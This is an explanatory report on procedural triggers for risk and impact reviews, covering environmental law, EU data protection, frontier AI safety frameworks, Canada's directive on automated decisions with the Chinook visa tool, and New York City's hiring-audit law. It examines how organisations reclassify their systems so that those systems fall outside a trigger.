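# Procedural triggers for AI risk review, and how reclassification avoids them

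## What starts a risk review

A review trigger is a condition that, once met, obliges an organisation to carry out a risk review. Public bodies and AI companies run far more systems than their staff could study in depth, so the rules start with a quick test, such as whether a system makes a formal decision or whether a model has passed some level of ability. Only systems that meet the test get a full study. Whoever describes a system for this test therefore has considerable influence over whether anyone examines it later. Reclassification means describing a system so that it falls outside the trigger, whether deliberately, by habit or through an honest reading of an unclear rule.

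The best figures on how long a full review takes come from environmental law, because US federal agencies have worked under such a rule since 1970. *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the process, gives a median of 2.2 years for the full statements that agencies finished in 2024. That is elapsed time and includes months when nobody was working on the document, so it overstates the labour. At the Department of Transportation, a shorter study called an "environmental assessment" still took 9.6 months on average. That average counts only assessments that staff both began and finished between 2021 and 2023, which leaves out the slowest. Agencies could not prepare a full statement for every minor project, and about 99% of environmental analyses take a lighter route.

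### From environmental law to AI developers

Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in 1969. To force agencies to act on the new environmental policy, lawmakers required them to write a detailed statement for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". *National Environmental Policy Act*, by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), reproduces this core provision. Officials then had to work out which actions it covered.

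The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) describes how agencies came to sort actions under that phrase. If an action belongs to a type that normally has no significant effect, the agency applies a "categorical exclusion" and goes ahead with minimal paperwork. If the effects are unknown or look minor, it writes an environmental assessment. It must write a full impact statement only if a significant effect is reasonably foreseeable. Exclusions make up over 95% of the analyses. Scarlett (2026), the Council's chairman, counts over 2,000 of them at more than 80 agencies in *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions*, and tells officials to look for one before starting a longer review. An agency that does write an assessment may close it with a "finding of no significant impact". This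 is an early example of a negative determination, which is a recorded finding that the case does not meet the trigger.

A similar pattern appeared in data protection. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must carry out an impact assessment before any processing "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. National authorities must publish a list of operations that require an assessment, and may also publish a list of exempt operations.

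*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) drew directly on both traditions in proposing that public agencies assess automated decision systems before acquiring them. It added public comment and access for outside researchers, which the European data protection assessment lacks. The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) provides draft legislation for deciding which systems need an assessment. Its annexes list systems that always need one and systems that never do. For everything else, the authority fills in a screening questionnaire, publishes its answers within two weeks, and carries out a full assessment if the answers indicate at least a "substantial" risk.

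Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, wrote triggers for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing their models for severe risks and acting on the results. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, now at version 3.4 (2026), is an early example. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found twelve companies with frameworks after the 2024 Seoul AI summit. It describes the ideal structure as "if-then": if a measured indicator of risk reaches a set level, the protective measures must reach a matching level. The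 testing that produces these measurements also needs something to start it.

For much of the industry, the trigger for a risk review has been a model's release. A system card, the public report on a model's safety tests, usually accompanies the launch, and in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI committed to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release. But a model can do a lot of work before then through internal deployment, which is its use by the developer's own staff or systems before or without public release. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to cover internal deployment in their frameworks.

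GovAI names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as regulation that builds on voluntary rules. OpenAI now keeps both a *Preparedness Framework*, which defines its own capability thresholds, and a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which depends on legal thresholds for computing power. Neither document is settled. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered its original framework, most of which dates from December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

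### Kinds of trigger

*Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report by Moss and colleagues at the research institute Data & Society, compares five older forms of impact assessment and uses the term "catalyzing event" for whatever triggers an assessment. Some of these events are set by statute, and others are voluntary, such as a city council's decision to find out how a new development will affect its budget. In AI governance, the events fall into seven kinds. One of the examples below, the EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, is not yet in force. National Law Review reported in August 2026 that the EU had moved their start date to 2 December 2027.

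| Kind of trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Formal decision | The European Law Institute's rules cover systems that make a public authority's decisions or support the people making them. Canada's federal directive draws a similar line. |
| Category of use | The EU AI Act attaches duties to systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, among other uses. |
| Capability or compute threshold | OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area. |
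| Change to a system | Under the EU's data protection rules, a controller must, where necessary, check its processing against the earlier assessment, at least when the risk changes. |
| Stage of release | OpenAI publishes safety findings when it releases a frontier model. |
| Passage of time | Reisman and colleagues want agencies to repeat assessments on a recurring basis while a system is in use. |
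| Incident | Nike commissioned a human rights assessment after allegations of child labour in its supply chain. |

Most rules combine several kinds of trigger. The European data protection regulation, for example, contains a general risk test, a list of covered uses and a change trigger. Triggers also differ in how much they depend on how someone describes the system. A review scheduled by date leaves little room for dispute. An incident trigger works even if everyone misjudged the system beforehand, but only after someone has been harmed.

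### Four questions for the rule-writer

Whoever writes a trigger has to settle what to measure, against what baseline, at what moment, and who judges.

Harm is hard to observe in advance, so rules use stand-ins for it. Some US exclusions apply only to projects "less than one mile in length". Two officials with a map will agree on whether a project meets that limit, but they may disagree on whether it is "likely to result in a high risk". A short road can still run through a rare wetland, so agencies also look for "extraordinary circumstances", facts suggesting that a normally harmless action may do serious damage this time. Under Scarlett's guidance, such a fact does not by itself rule out the exclusion, so this second check depends on the agency's judgement.

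A risk review also depends on what the system is compared with. When consultants assessed a plan for coalbed gas wells in Wyoming in 2014, they compared it with a smaller set of wells and with no construction. For an AI system already in use, the natural comparison is an earlier version. The assessed baseline is the last version that somebody fully reviewed. An operator who compares each update only with the previous one may never see a large change, however far the system has drifted from that baseline.

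An otherwise sound review can fail if it happens too late or too early. *Assembling Accountability* notes that US agencies may carry out a privacy assessment at any point before launch, and that critics worry the results come too late to change the design. A review is too early if nobody has decided on the features that matter. *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the part of the US Code that contains NEPA, addresses this by defining a "proposal" as the stage when an agency has a goal, is actively preparing to decide how to reach it, and can meaningfully evaluate the effects. OpenAI applies safeguards earlier when the danger is greater. Those for High capability apply at deployment, while those for Critical capability apply during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

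The organisation under review very often acts as its own judge. A European controller decides for itself whether its processing is high-risk. In the United States, an older regulation, the Council on Environmental Quality's *Major Federal action* (2016), defined a major action partly by its effects. Since 2023 the statute has defined it as one that the agency carrying it out "determines" is subject to substantial federal control. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. *Assembling Accountability* calls this sort of arrangement "actor/forum collapse", where the body that ought to explain itself and the body that ought to question it sit in the same institution. As a partial remedy, the European Law Institute would let authorities screen their own systems but require them to send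 the answers to a supervisor. Another partial remedy is in place at Anthropic, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's board, has had authority since April 2026 to request outside review of the company's risk reports.

### Why cases gather just below the line

In a simple model, each system has a risk score *x*, and a review is due if *x* reaches a threshold *t*. The organisation that operates the system reports *x* and pays the cost *c* of any review that follows.

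Suppose a system needs a review when its reported score is at least *t* = 50, and a review takes *c* = 10 weeks of staff time. The operator can lower the score by dropping a feature, splitting one project into two, arguing for a more lenient reading of a question, or just writing a lower number. Suppose this takes *k* = 2 weeks per point. Lowering a score of *x* to one point below the threshold then takes *k*(*x* − *t* + 1) weeks, which saves time whenever it is less than *c*. Going from 53 to 49 takes 8 weeks, 2 fewer than the review. Going from 54 to 49 takes 10 weeks, so the operator saves no time by avoiding the review.

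Suppose there are 200 systems, ten at each score from 40 to 59, and half the operators at every score report truthfully regardless of the consequences.

| Score | Systems truly at this score | Systems reported at this score |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 10 | 10 |
| 49 | 10 | 30 |
| 50, 51, 52 and 53 (each) | 10 | 5 |
| 54 | 10 | 10 |

Twenty systems that were due a review have escaped it and are now at 49, along with ten that belong there. The longer a review takes, the more systems escape. If *c* were 20 weeks, operators would find it worthwhile to move systems from as high as 58 down to 49, and 45 systems would escape.

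Lowering the threshold *t* to 46 catches the 20 high-risk systems that had escaped review, but it also causes 20 needless reviews. Bringing a system at 50 under the new threshold takes 10 weeks, so its operator doesn't try, and all 100 systems at 50 or above are reviewed. The needless reviews all fall on truthful operators with systems at 46 to 49, while less scrupulous operators in that range get their scores down to 45. Low-risk cases are usually more common than high-risk ones, as the environmental figures suggest. With thirty systems at each score from 46 to 49 instead of ten, the needless reviews rise to 60, while the number of escapes caught stays at 20.

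A one-in-five chance of a fine worth 50 weeks adds an expected penalty of 10 weeks for false reports, which is enough to stop misreporting entirely in this example, provided that somebody can find out the true score. The example understates how easy it is to change *x* when it is a description rather than a number. Renaming a tool a "pilot" may take one sentence, so *k* is close to zero and even a system far above the line can end up below it.

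### Exemption, ambiguity and evasion

A cluster of cases at 49 does not prove that anybody cheated. An agency that shortens a planned road from 1.1 miles to 0.9 to fit an exclusion has used the rule lawfully and disturbed less ground. Exclusions exist for good reason. *Categorical Exclusions*, a book chapter on their use and abuse, starts from the fact that staff and money for detailed analysis are limited, and treats choosing where to use them as critical to making the law work.

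In cases of honest ambiguity, the operator tries to apply the rule, but its wording does not settle the case. For example, two careful controllers could disagree about whether the same processing is likely to be high-risk. Developers' frameworks contain a good deal of this ambiguity. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. They scored written commitments, not what the companies do. But they found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as large as pausing development, and thresholds that depend on words like "severe". With wording that loose, an outsider often cannot determine whether a company has kept a commitment.

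In deliberate evasion, the operator knows the item meets the trigger but describes it as something else. *Assembling Accountability* warns that if a law leaves too many exceptions, organisations will shift their activities to "game" the trigger or avoid assessment altogether. Like the arithmetic above, this prediction is based on incentives rather than a count of cases.

Counting cases of deliberate avoidance would be hard, because public records tend to give the label but not the reason for it. Sometimes they omit even the label, since agencies need not tell the public each time they apply an exclusion adopted from another agency. Reisman and colleagues describe how the data analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge. This made the system less visible to the City Council than if the city had bought it, and the mayor's office declined to renew the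 contract after the system became public knowledge. An outsider could not tell from these facts whether the gift was meant to avoid scrutiny or the department never thought about procurement rules. Reisman and colleagues propose assessing every automated decision system before deployment, however the agency acquired it, which would work in either case.

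## Tools that make or support a formal decision

Canada's federal government ties its review trigger to formal decisions. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment before it uses an automated decision system on real cases. The directive covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it. Yet Canada's immigration department used a tool called Chinook on visa applications for years without a completed assessment because, it maintained, the tool made no decisions.

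### What Canada's directive covers

In the directive's 2023 text, an administrative decision is one that an authorised official makes under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown, and that "affects legal rights, privileges or interests". Approving a benefit, hiring a public servant and opening an investigation into someone's conduct all count. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out five conditions, and a system needs an assessment only if it meets all of them:

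- A federal department uses it. This takes in about 97 institutions but not, for example, the Canada Revenue Agency.
- The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
- It makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process.
- It replaces or assists human judgement.
- It is in production.

A system supports a decision if it gives the officer a score, a summary, a recommendation or just information, even when the officer has the final say. This broad definition covers mistakes introduced earlier in the process, which a rule limited to final decisions would miss. For example, software might condense a forty-page application into a few lines and leave out a letter from the applicant's employer. An officer who sees only the summary may then refuse the visa because the applicant appears to have no ties to a job at home.

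The directive applies to simple rules and statistical formulas as well as machine learning, provided that they perform part of the judgement in a decision. A program that rejects applicants under 18 because the regulations require it is out of scope, since there is nothing to judge. Spam filters and programs that check whether a form is complete are also out of scope. A program that sorts applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria is in scope.

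### How a questionnaire sets the level of review

Once a system is in scope, its department fills in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data carry up to 55 points and questions about effects on people up to 52, but the type of decision carries at most 8. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. If the department earns at least 80% of those points, it may deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage, determines which of four levels the system falls into.

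| Level | Score | Outside expert review | Who may make the final decision | Approval needed to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system | None |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | The department's deputy head |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | The Treasury Board |

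The requirements in the table come from the 2023 text, which also requires more staff training and public explanation as the level rises. At Level II and above, the department must notify the people affected, and from Level III it must also publish an account of the system.

The 15% deduction can lower a system's level. A system with 90 risk points out of 169 scores 53%, which is Level III. If its department earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, the deduction lowers the score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. The department then no longer needs its deputy head's approval or a human to make the final decision. That may be a fair reward for careful work, but the department answers the questions itself. Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer chooses the option with the lowest score, so a team that has not looked into a risk can end up with a lower level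 than one that has.

In *Fair Process*, a law thesis on automation in Canadian immigration, Tao (2025) found that no department had ever rated a system high (Level III) or very high. The systems included one that mines data for signs of immigration fraud and one that uses facial recognition to track people facing removal from Canada. Perhaps departments avoid building riskier systems, or reduce the risks before rating them. But lenient self-scoring would also explain why even systems like these were not rated high.

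For systems at the riskier levels, the assessment requires a human to make the final decision. This matters for Chinook because the presence of a human decision-maker can't also be a reason to skip the assessment. Until someone has done the assessment, nobody knows whether the system needs that safeguard.

### Chinook

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using Chinook, a Microsoft Excel tool for processing applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits, in March 2018. Without it, officers click through several slow screens in the department's case management system. According to IRCC's *Processing aids*, Chinook shows an applicant's details on one screen, helps assign files, and lets officers prepare a decision, with reasons if they refuse. The decision and reasons then go back into the case management system. IRCC credits Chinook with raising the number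 of applications processed by up to 35%, depending on the office.

*Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools* (Mach, 2026) reports that most immigration lawyers first heard of Chinook in July 2021. An IRCC official had described it in an affidavit after a student, Abigail Ocran, challenged the refusal of her study permit. The affidavit showed that Chinook did more than organize information on a screen. Officers could view many applications on one spreadsheet, process them in batches, and create "risk indicators" and "local word flags" to mark files of concern or priority, according to Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*. The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* reports that Chinook also suggested standard wording for refusal letters.

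IRCC's defence has hardly changed since. IRCC's *CIMM — Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022), a briefing for the House of Commons immigration committee, stated that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence or decision-making algorithms and that an officer always makes the final decision. A later briefing, IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), added that experienced officers write the indicators and keywords. Some of these help the applicant, such as one that marks wedding trips for faster processing.

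Even if all of this is true, Chinook could still be in scope, because the directive can apply to a tool that doesn't use AI or make decisions. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* gives a narrower test, under which a tool needs no assessment if it doesn't "recommend or make an administrative decision about a client". That test leaves out tools that only assist. But the 2024 briefing describes Chinook as a tool that "supports decision-makers", and IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), written for the minister to use in Parliament, states that the department assesses "all automated systems that support officer decision-making", with or without AI. By IRCC's own description, Chinook belongs among the tools it assesses.

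The department has two better arguments. One is that Chinook only shows existing information more conveniently, which aids judgement no more than a larger monitor does. This holds for the display but not for the flags, because somebody chose which words and traits to flag. *Processing aids* also mentions that Chinook displays notes that other automated tools have generated about an application. The other argument is that Chinook dates from 2018, before the directive's cut-off. IRCC relies on the same cut-off for its electronic travel authorisation system, which approves some travellers without an officer and has no assessment. But IRCC has updated Chinook several times since 2018 and has been moving it to the cloud, and the directive covers older systems once they are significantly changed.

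In 2022 the Canadian House of Commons immigration committee called for an independent assessment of Chinook. IRCC agreed to carry out an impact assessment itself, but presented it as a response to the committee rather than a duty under the directive. It expected to finish in autumn 2023, and the briefing dated February 2024 still gave that as the expected date. The department's table of its tools lists an assessment as "In progress" for a processing aid that gathers application information into one spreadsheet, a description that fits Chinook. Tao's list of IRCC's published assessments has none under Chinook's name. It has one from March 2025 for an "Administrative Activities Support Tool", but the title alone doesn't show whether that is Chinook, a successor or something else.

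### What the Federal Court decided

Arguments about Chinook have done little to help applicants in court. In Ocran's case, part of the dispute was that IRCC had not kept the spreadsheets, so they were missing from the court record. The judge dismissed the case in 2022 on other grounds without deciding the spreadsheet issue, according to *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools*, from CILA, an association of immigration lawyers.

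The leading case is *Haghshenas*, from 2023. IRCC had refused a man a work permit, and he argued that AI, in the form of Chinook, had produced the decision. BC Injury Law's *Federal Court Greenlights Use of AI to Write Legal Decisions* reproduces the reasoning of Justice Brown, who found that an officer had made the decision. Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which IRCC denies, but held that this didn't matter because the court had to judge whether the decision was reasonable. Holding otherwise would "elevate process over substance", a phrase quoted in Fasken's *Aye-Aye to AI* (2023).

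Later judges have followed this approach. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* explains that an applicant must connect the tool to a specific error. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI* describes a case in which the court dismissed a family's concerns about Chinook as speculation because the family had no evidence of how it had affected the officer. Such evidence is hard to get. In *Mehrara*, from 2024, Justice Battista held that an officer's working notes, the risk indicators and the spreadsheet need not be part of the court record. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* sums up what applicants are entitled to know about such tools as "not much at all". The applicants in *Mehrara* won, but CILA notes that they did so for reasons unrelated to Chinook.

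IRCC says that any flag on an application appears in the notes in the main system, so the applicant may find some trace of it. The department won't release the keywords, arguing that releasing them would help people commit fraud.

These rulings are little help in deciding whether Chinook needed an impact assessment. A judge reviewing a refusal decides whether the officer's reasons hold up in that one file, whereas an impact assessment is done before anyone uses the tool and covers its possible effects on everyone who applies. If a badly chosen keyword made officers slightly more suspicious of thousands of applicants, each refusal might still look reasonable on its own.

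### The triage models that IRCC did assess

IRCC has assessed other tools from the same period. It began using machine learning in 2018 to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India, and in 2022 it updated those models and added a third for the rest of the world. Tao describes how they work. Rules written by officers first remove certain applications. The model then sorts the rest into three tiers, using decision trees trained on about three years of past cases. Tier 1 holds routine applications with a very high expected approval rate (IRCC set the threshold at 99%). The model can't refuse anyone, but it automatically approves the eligibility of Tier 1 applicants, and an officer checks only whether there is a security or other reason to keep them out. Officers assess everyone else in full, along with about 10% of Tier 1 as a quality check.

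These models clearly make part of a decision, so IRCC could not easily argue that the directive didn't cover them. Its assessment led to a published questionnaire and a review by outside experts. IRCC completed the review in 2018 but did not release it until January 2025. Publication also let critics dispute specific claims. The department had described the applicants as not particularly vulnerable, since a refusal might mean they miss a holiday or a meeting. Tao objects that some are trying to see family, and that others need a visa to reach Canada and claim asylum.

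The department's table also lists four triage tools as needing no assessment, including one for study permits, that assign applications to officers using "rules developed by officers only". IRCC reasons that a tool that only assigns work makes no decision about anyone. That seems right if these tools only balance workloads. But under the government's guide, a system is in scope if it relies on rules that people developed using their experience and judgement, and triage is exempt only when the rules come from legislation and leave nothing to interpret. The tools appear to meet the trigger if they send harder-looking cases to particular officers, but the table doesn't give enough detail to tell whether they do.

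### How many systems go unassessed

As of June 2025, Tao counted 26 published assessments across the federal government, 11 of them from IRCC. The government's AI Register, a public list of its AI systems, has 409 entries. The number of assessments is about 6% of the number of entries, but this is not a compliance rate, because many of the listed systems have nothing to do with administrative decisions and others may predate the directive. The register is also incomplete. The OECD describes it as an early version that officials assembled from existing sources, such as published assessments and answers to questions in Parliament.

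About 86% of the registered systems are for internal use, mostly to make staff more efficient. Excluding all of these from the count would be a mistake, because Chinook is also an internal efficiency tool. A list of AI systems might also leave out a spreadsheet that its owner describes as free of AI. To count how many departments comply, someone would have to check each system, including those that don't use AI, and record why it does or doesn't need an assessment.

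Some of those records exist, but the public rarely sees them. Tao found a negative determination for an AI transcription project at the Immigration and Refugee Board, the tribunal that hears asylum claims, in documents obtained through an access to information request. In November 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed that, before launching a system, departments confirm to the Secretariat that they comply with the directive. This would help with systems that departments already regard as covered, but it would help less with a tool like Chinook, which its department believes is not covered.

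### Scores and sorting tools in Europe

The UK Home Office used a similar sorting step from 2015 to 2020. Its "streaming" tool rated visa applicants green, amber or red, partly by nationality, before an official decided the case. Much like IRCC, the Home Office maintained that the tool directed applications to the right level of scrutiny and that officials judged each one on its merits. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, brought a legal challenge with the campaign group Foxglove. They argued that the tool discriminated by nationality and created a feedback loop, since past refusals helped put a nationality on the high-risk list and the rating then encouraged more refusals. The Home Office suspended the tool in August 2020, before a court could rule, without accepting the allegations. The Canadian committee that asked for an assessment of Chinook also urged its government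 to study this case.

The EU's highest court did rule on a similar defence, in a case about credit scores. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) lists creditworthiness checks before a loan as a typical use of automated decision-making. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a woman a score, and a bank then refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company would disclose only the general method, and argued that the bank had made the decision about her, not SCHUFA.

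In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumer loans to people with poor scores in almost every case. The judges also worried that people would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The credit agency SCHUFA could then treat its score as mere preparation, and the applicant would have to seek an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked.

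On this reasoning, the test is how much the final decision-maker relies on the output, regardless of how the tool's maker labels it. The same regulation's trigger for an impact assessment is wider. It covers systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people when significant decisions are based on the results. It omits the word "solely", so adding a human reviewer doesn't remove the duty to assess.

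The UK has since changed its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so having an official approve whatever the computer suggests no longer takes a decision out of this category. The Act also relaxed the limits on solely automated decisions, keeping the stricter ones mainly for sensitive data such as health records. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government calling the result a "more permissive framework". Organisations must still provide safeguards, including a way to contest the decision.

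Much now depends on how "meaningful" is defined. Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) reports that the UK's data protection regulator published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. According to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, ministers may also define the term through secondary legislation, so they could change what counts as meaningful without a new Act.

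### How much the human decides

IRCC maintains that officers using Chinook review applications as thoroughly as before. It bases its efficiency claims partly on a sample study from December 2020, which found that the tool saved 18–30% of officers' time. That saving could come entirely from shorter waits for screens to load, but it could also come from officers reading less, and a study of speed can't distinguish the two. The department also doesn't keep overall statistics on how often the flags appear.

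Lawyers for visa applicants suspect that officers are reading less. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who has represented several hundred applicants, told Mach that complete applications often come back with generic refusals that ignore the evidence. Her clients are not a representative sample, since people seldom hire a lawyer after a visa is approved, and she also blames pressure on officers to work faster. Her colleague Karina Juma argues more generally that a tool has in effect made a recommendation if the way it sorts or presents information leads an officer to a different result.

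IRCC's design choices suggest that it takes this risk seriously elsewhere. Its fraud-detection tool looks for patterns in past cases, but the department doesn't pass the results directly to the officers who decide applications, partly so that they don't refuse someone just because a system flagged them. It also trains officers not to treat a lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse. With the visa triage models, officers don't see which tier an application is in. But as Tao notes, an officer who has to assess eligibility can infer that the file probably isn't in Tier 1.

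Evidence from other countries is mixed. When Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into categories of support, clerks could override the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. In experiments published in 2023, some of them with Dutch civil servants, the political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc did not find that people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to the same advice from a human expert. This is somewhat reassuring about blind faith in computers, but people may still follow advice from either source too readily.

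A high rate of agreement proves little about whether a tool influences officers, because they may agree with it simply because it is right. Suppose officers refuse 60 of every 100 flagged applications and 20 of every 100 unflagged ones. The flags might be identifying weak applications or causing refusals. The department could find out by hiding the flag on a random half of the flagged applications. If officers refused 45 of every 100 applications with hidden flags, seeing the flag would account for 15 of the 60 refusals.

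Regulators have started to spell out what a human reviewer needs. In its 2025 guidance, the Dutch data protection authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's output (summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*). Two months later, the EU's data protection supervisor published a report on common but flawed assumptions about human oversight (described in Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

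Tests of how heavily officers rely on a tool are useful for judging a system that is already running, but they work poorly as a trigger for a review that should happen before launch. At that point nobody has data on reliance, and the tool's owner can sincerely predict that officers will think for themselves. Canada's directive avoids this problem by asking only whether the tool assists the decision, which someone can answer from the design.

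## When operators judge whether their own systems are covered

IRCC decided that Chinook did not need an assessment, which IRCC itself would have had to carry out. This is self-classification, in which the organisation that would have to carry out or pay for a review decides whether its own system meets the trigger. Most AI rules work this way, but they differ in what they require of an organisation that decides its system is not covered. New York City's law on hiring software requires nothing further. US federal agencies must record some of these decisions and publish a summary, and under the EU AI Act developers will have to enter them in a database.

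### New York City's hiring law

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The law applies to "automated employment decision tools", which screen job candidates or staff seeking promotion. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

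The auditor, who must be independent, compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If the tool passes 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the "impact ratio" for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. Under a rule of thumb from federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests a problem worth investigating. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

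A tool needs an audit only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's rules say that this happens when an employer does any of the following:

- relies on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output alone
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement.

An employer that gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25% needs an audit. A second employer that uses the same software but gives the score 35% and the interview 40% does not need one, provided it never uses the score to overrule its other conclusions. The software may be equally biased in both cases. Few hiring managers work with fixed percentages, so in practice whether an employer needs an audit depends heavily on how it describes its process.

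The law places the duty on employers, though most lease their tools from software companies. The city has authority over local employers but not developers based elsewhere. As a result, the employer deciding whether the law applies knows how its managers use the score but may know little about how the software produces it.

### What a missing audit can mean

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023. The researchers drew the sample mainly from companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, so it leaned towards professional jobs. The students acted as job seekers, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. The researchers then checked the students'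 findings and invited employers to correct errors.

| Employers | Number checked | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With none at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. An employer with no published audit may use no hiring software, or may use it and have decided that the law doesn't apply. It may also have never heard of the law, be waiting for an auditor, or be keeping an audit to itself. Some audits may have been too hard to find. Several of these explanations are lawful and others are breaches, but an outsider can't tell which applies, so the figures don't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law.

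The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public lacks the information to tell whether an employer has complied. They could count the employers that had published audits, 18 of 391, but not how many should have. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 391 employers used covered tools, to 100%, if only those 18 did.

The researchers also emailed employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This fits the idea that employers make wide use of their discretion, but some of the 23 may have had no hiring software at all, and such a small sample may not be representative. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, not for jobs in New York City.

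Some employers seem to have misunderstood the test. A few posted statements that they don't rely solely on automated tools, but that isn't enough to exempt them, because a score can outweigh every other factor without being the only one. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't cover its tool, so employers that publish audits aren't always admitting that the law applies. Cautious companies may do more than the law requires, which makes it even harder to estimate how many covered tools exist.

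The audits that employers publish may also be the more favorable ones. Of 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to post it. *Null Compliance* also reports that one employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city. The paper treats this evidence as consistent with selective publication, but not as proof.

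Employers have a financial reason to be selective. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a federal discrimination case can cost much more. If an employer put its chance of being caught at 1%, the expected fine would be under $5,500 a year. Its lawyers might well advise that this is a smaller risk than publishing evidence that others could use to sue it. An employer with a poor result could also give the score slightly less weight and conclude that it no longer needs an audit.

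### How the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called the enforcement "ineffective".

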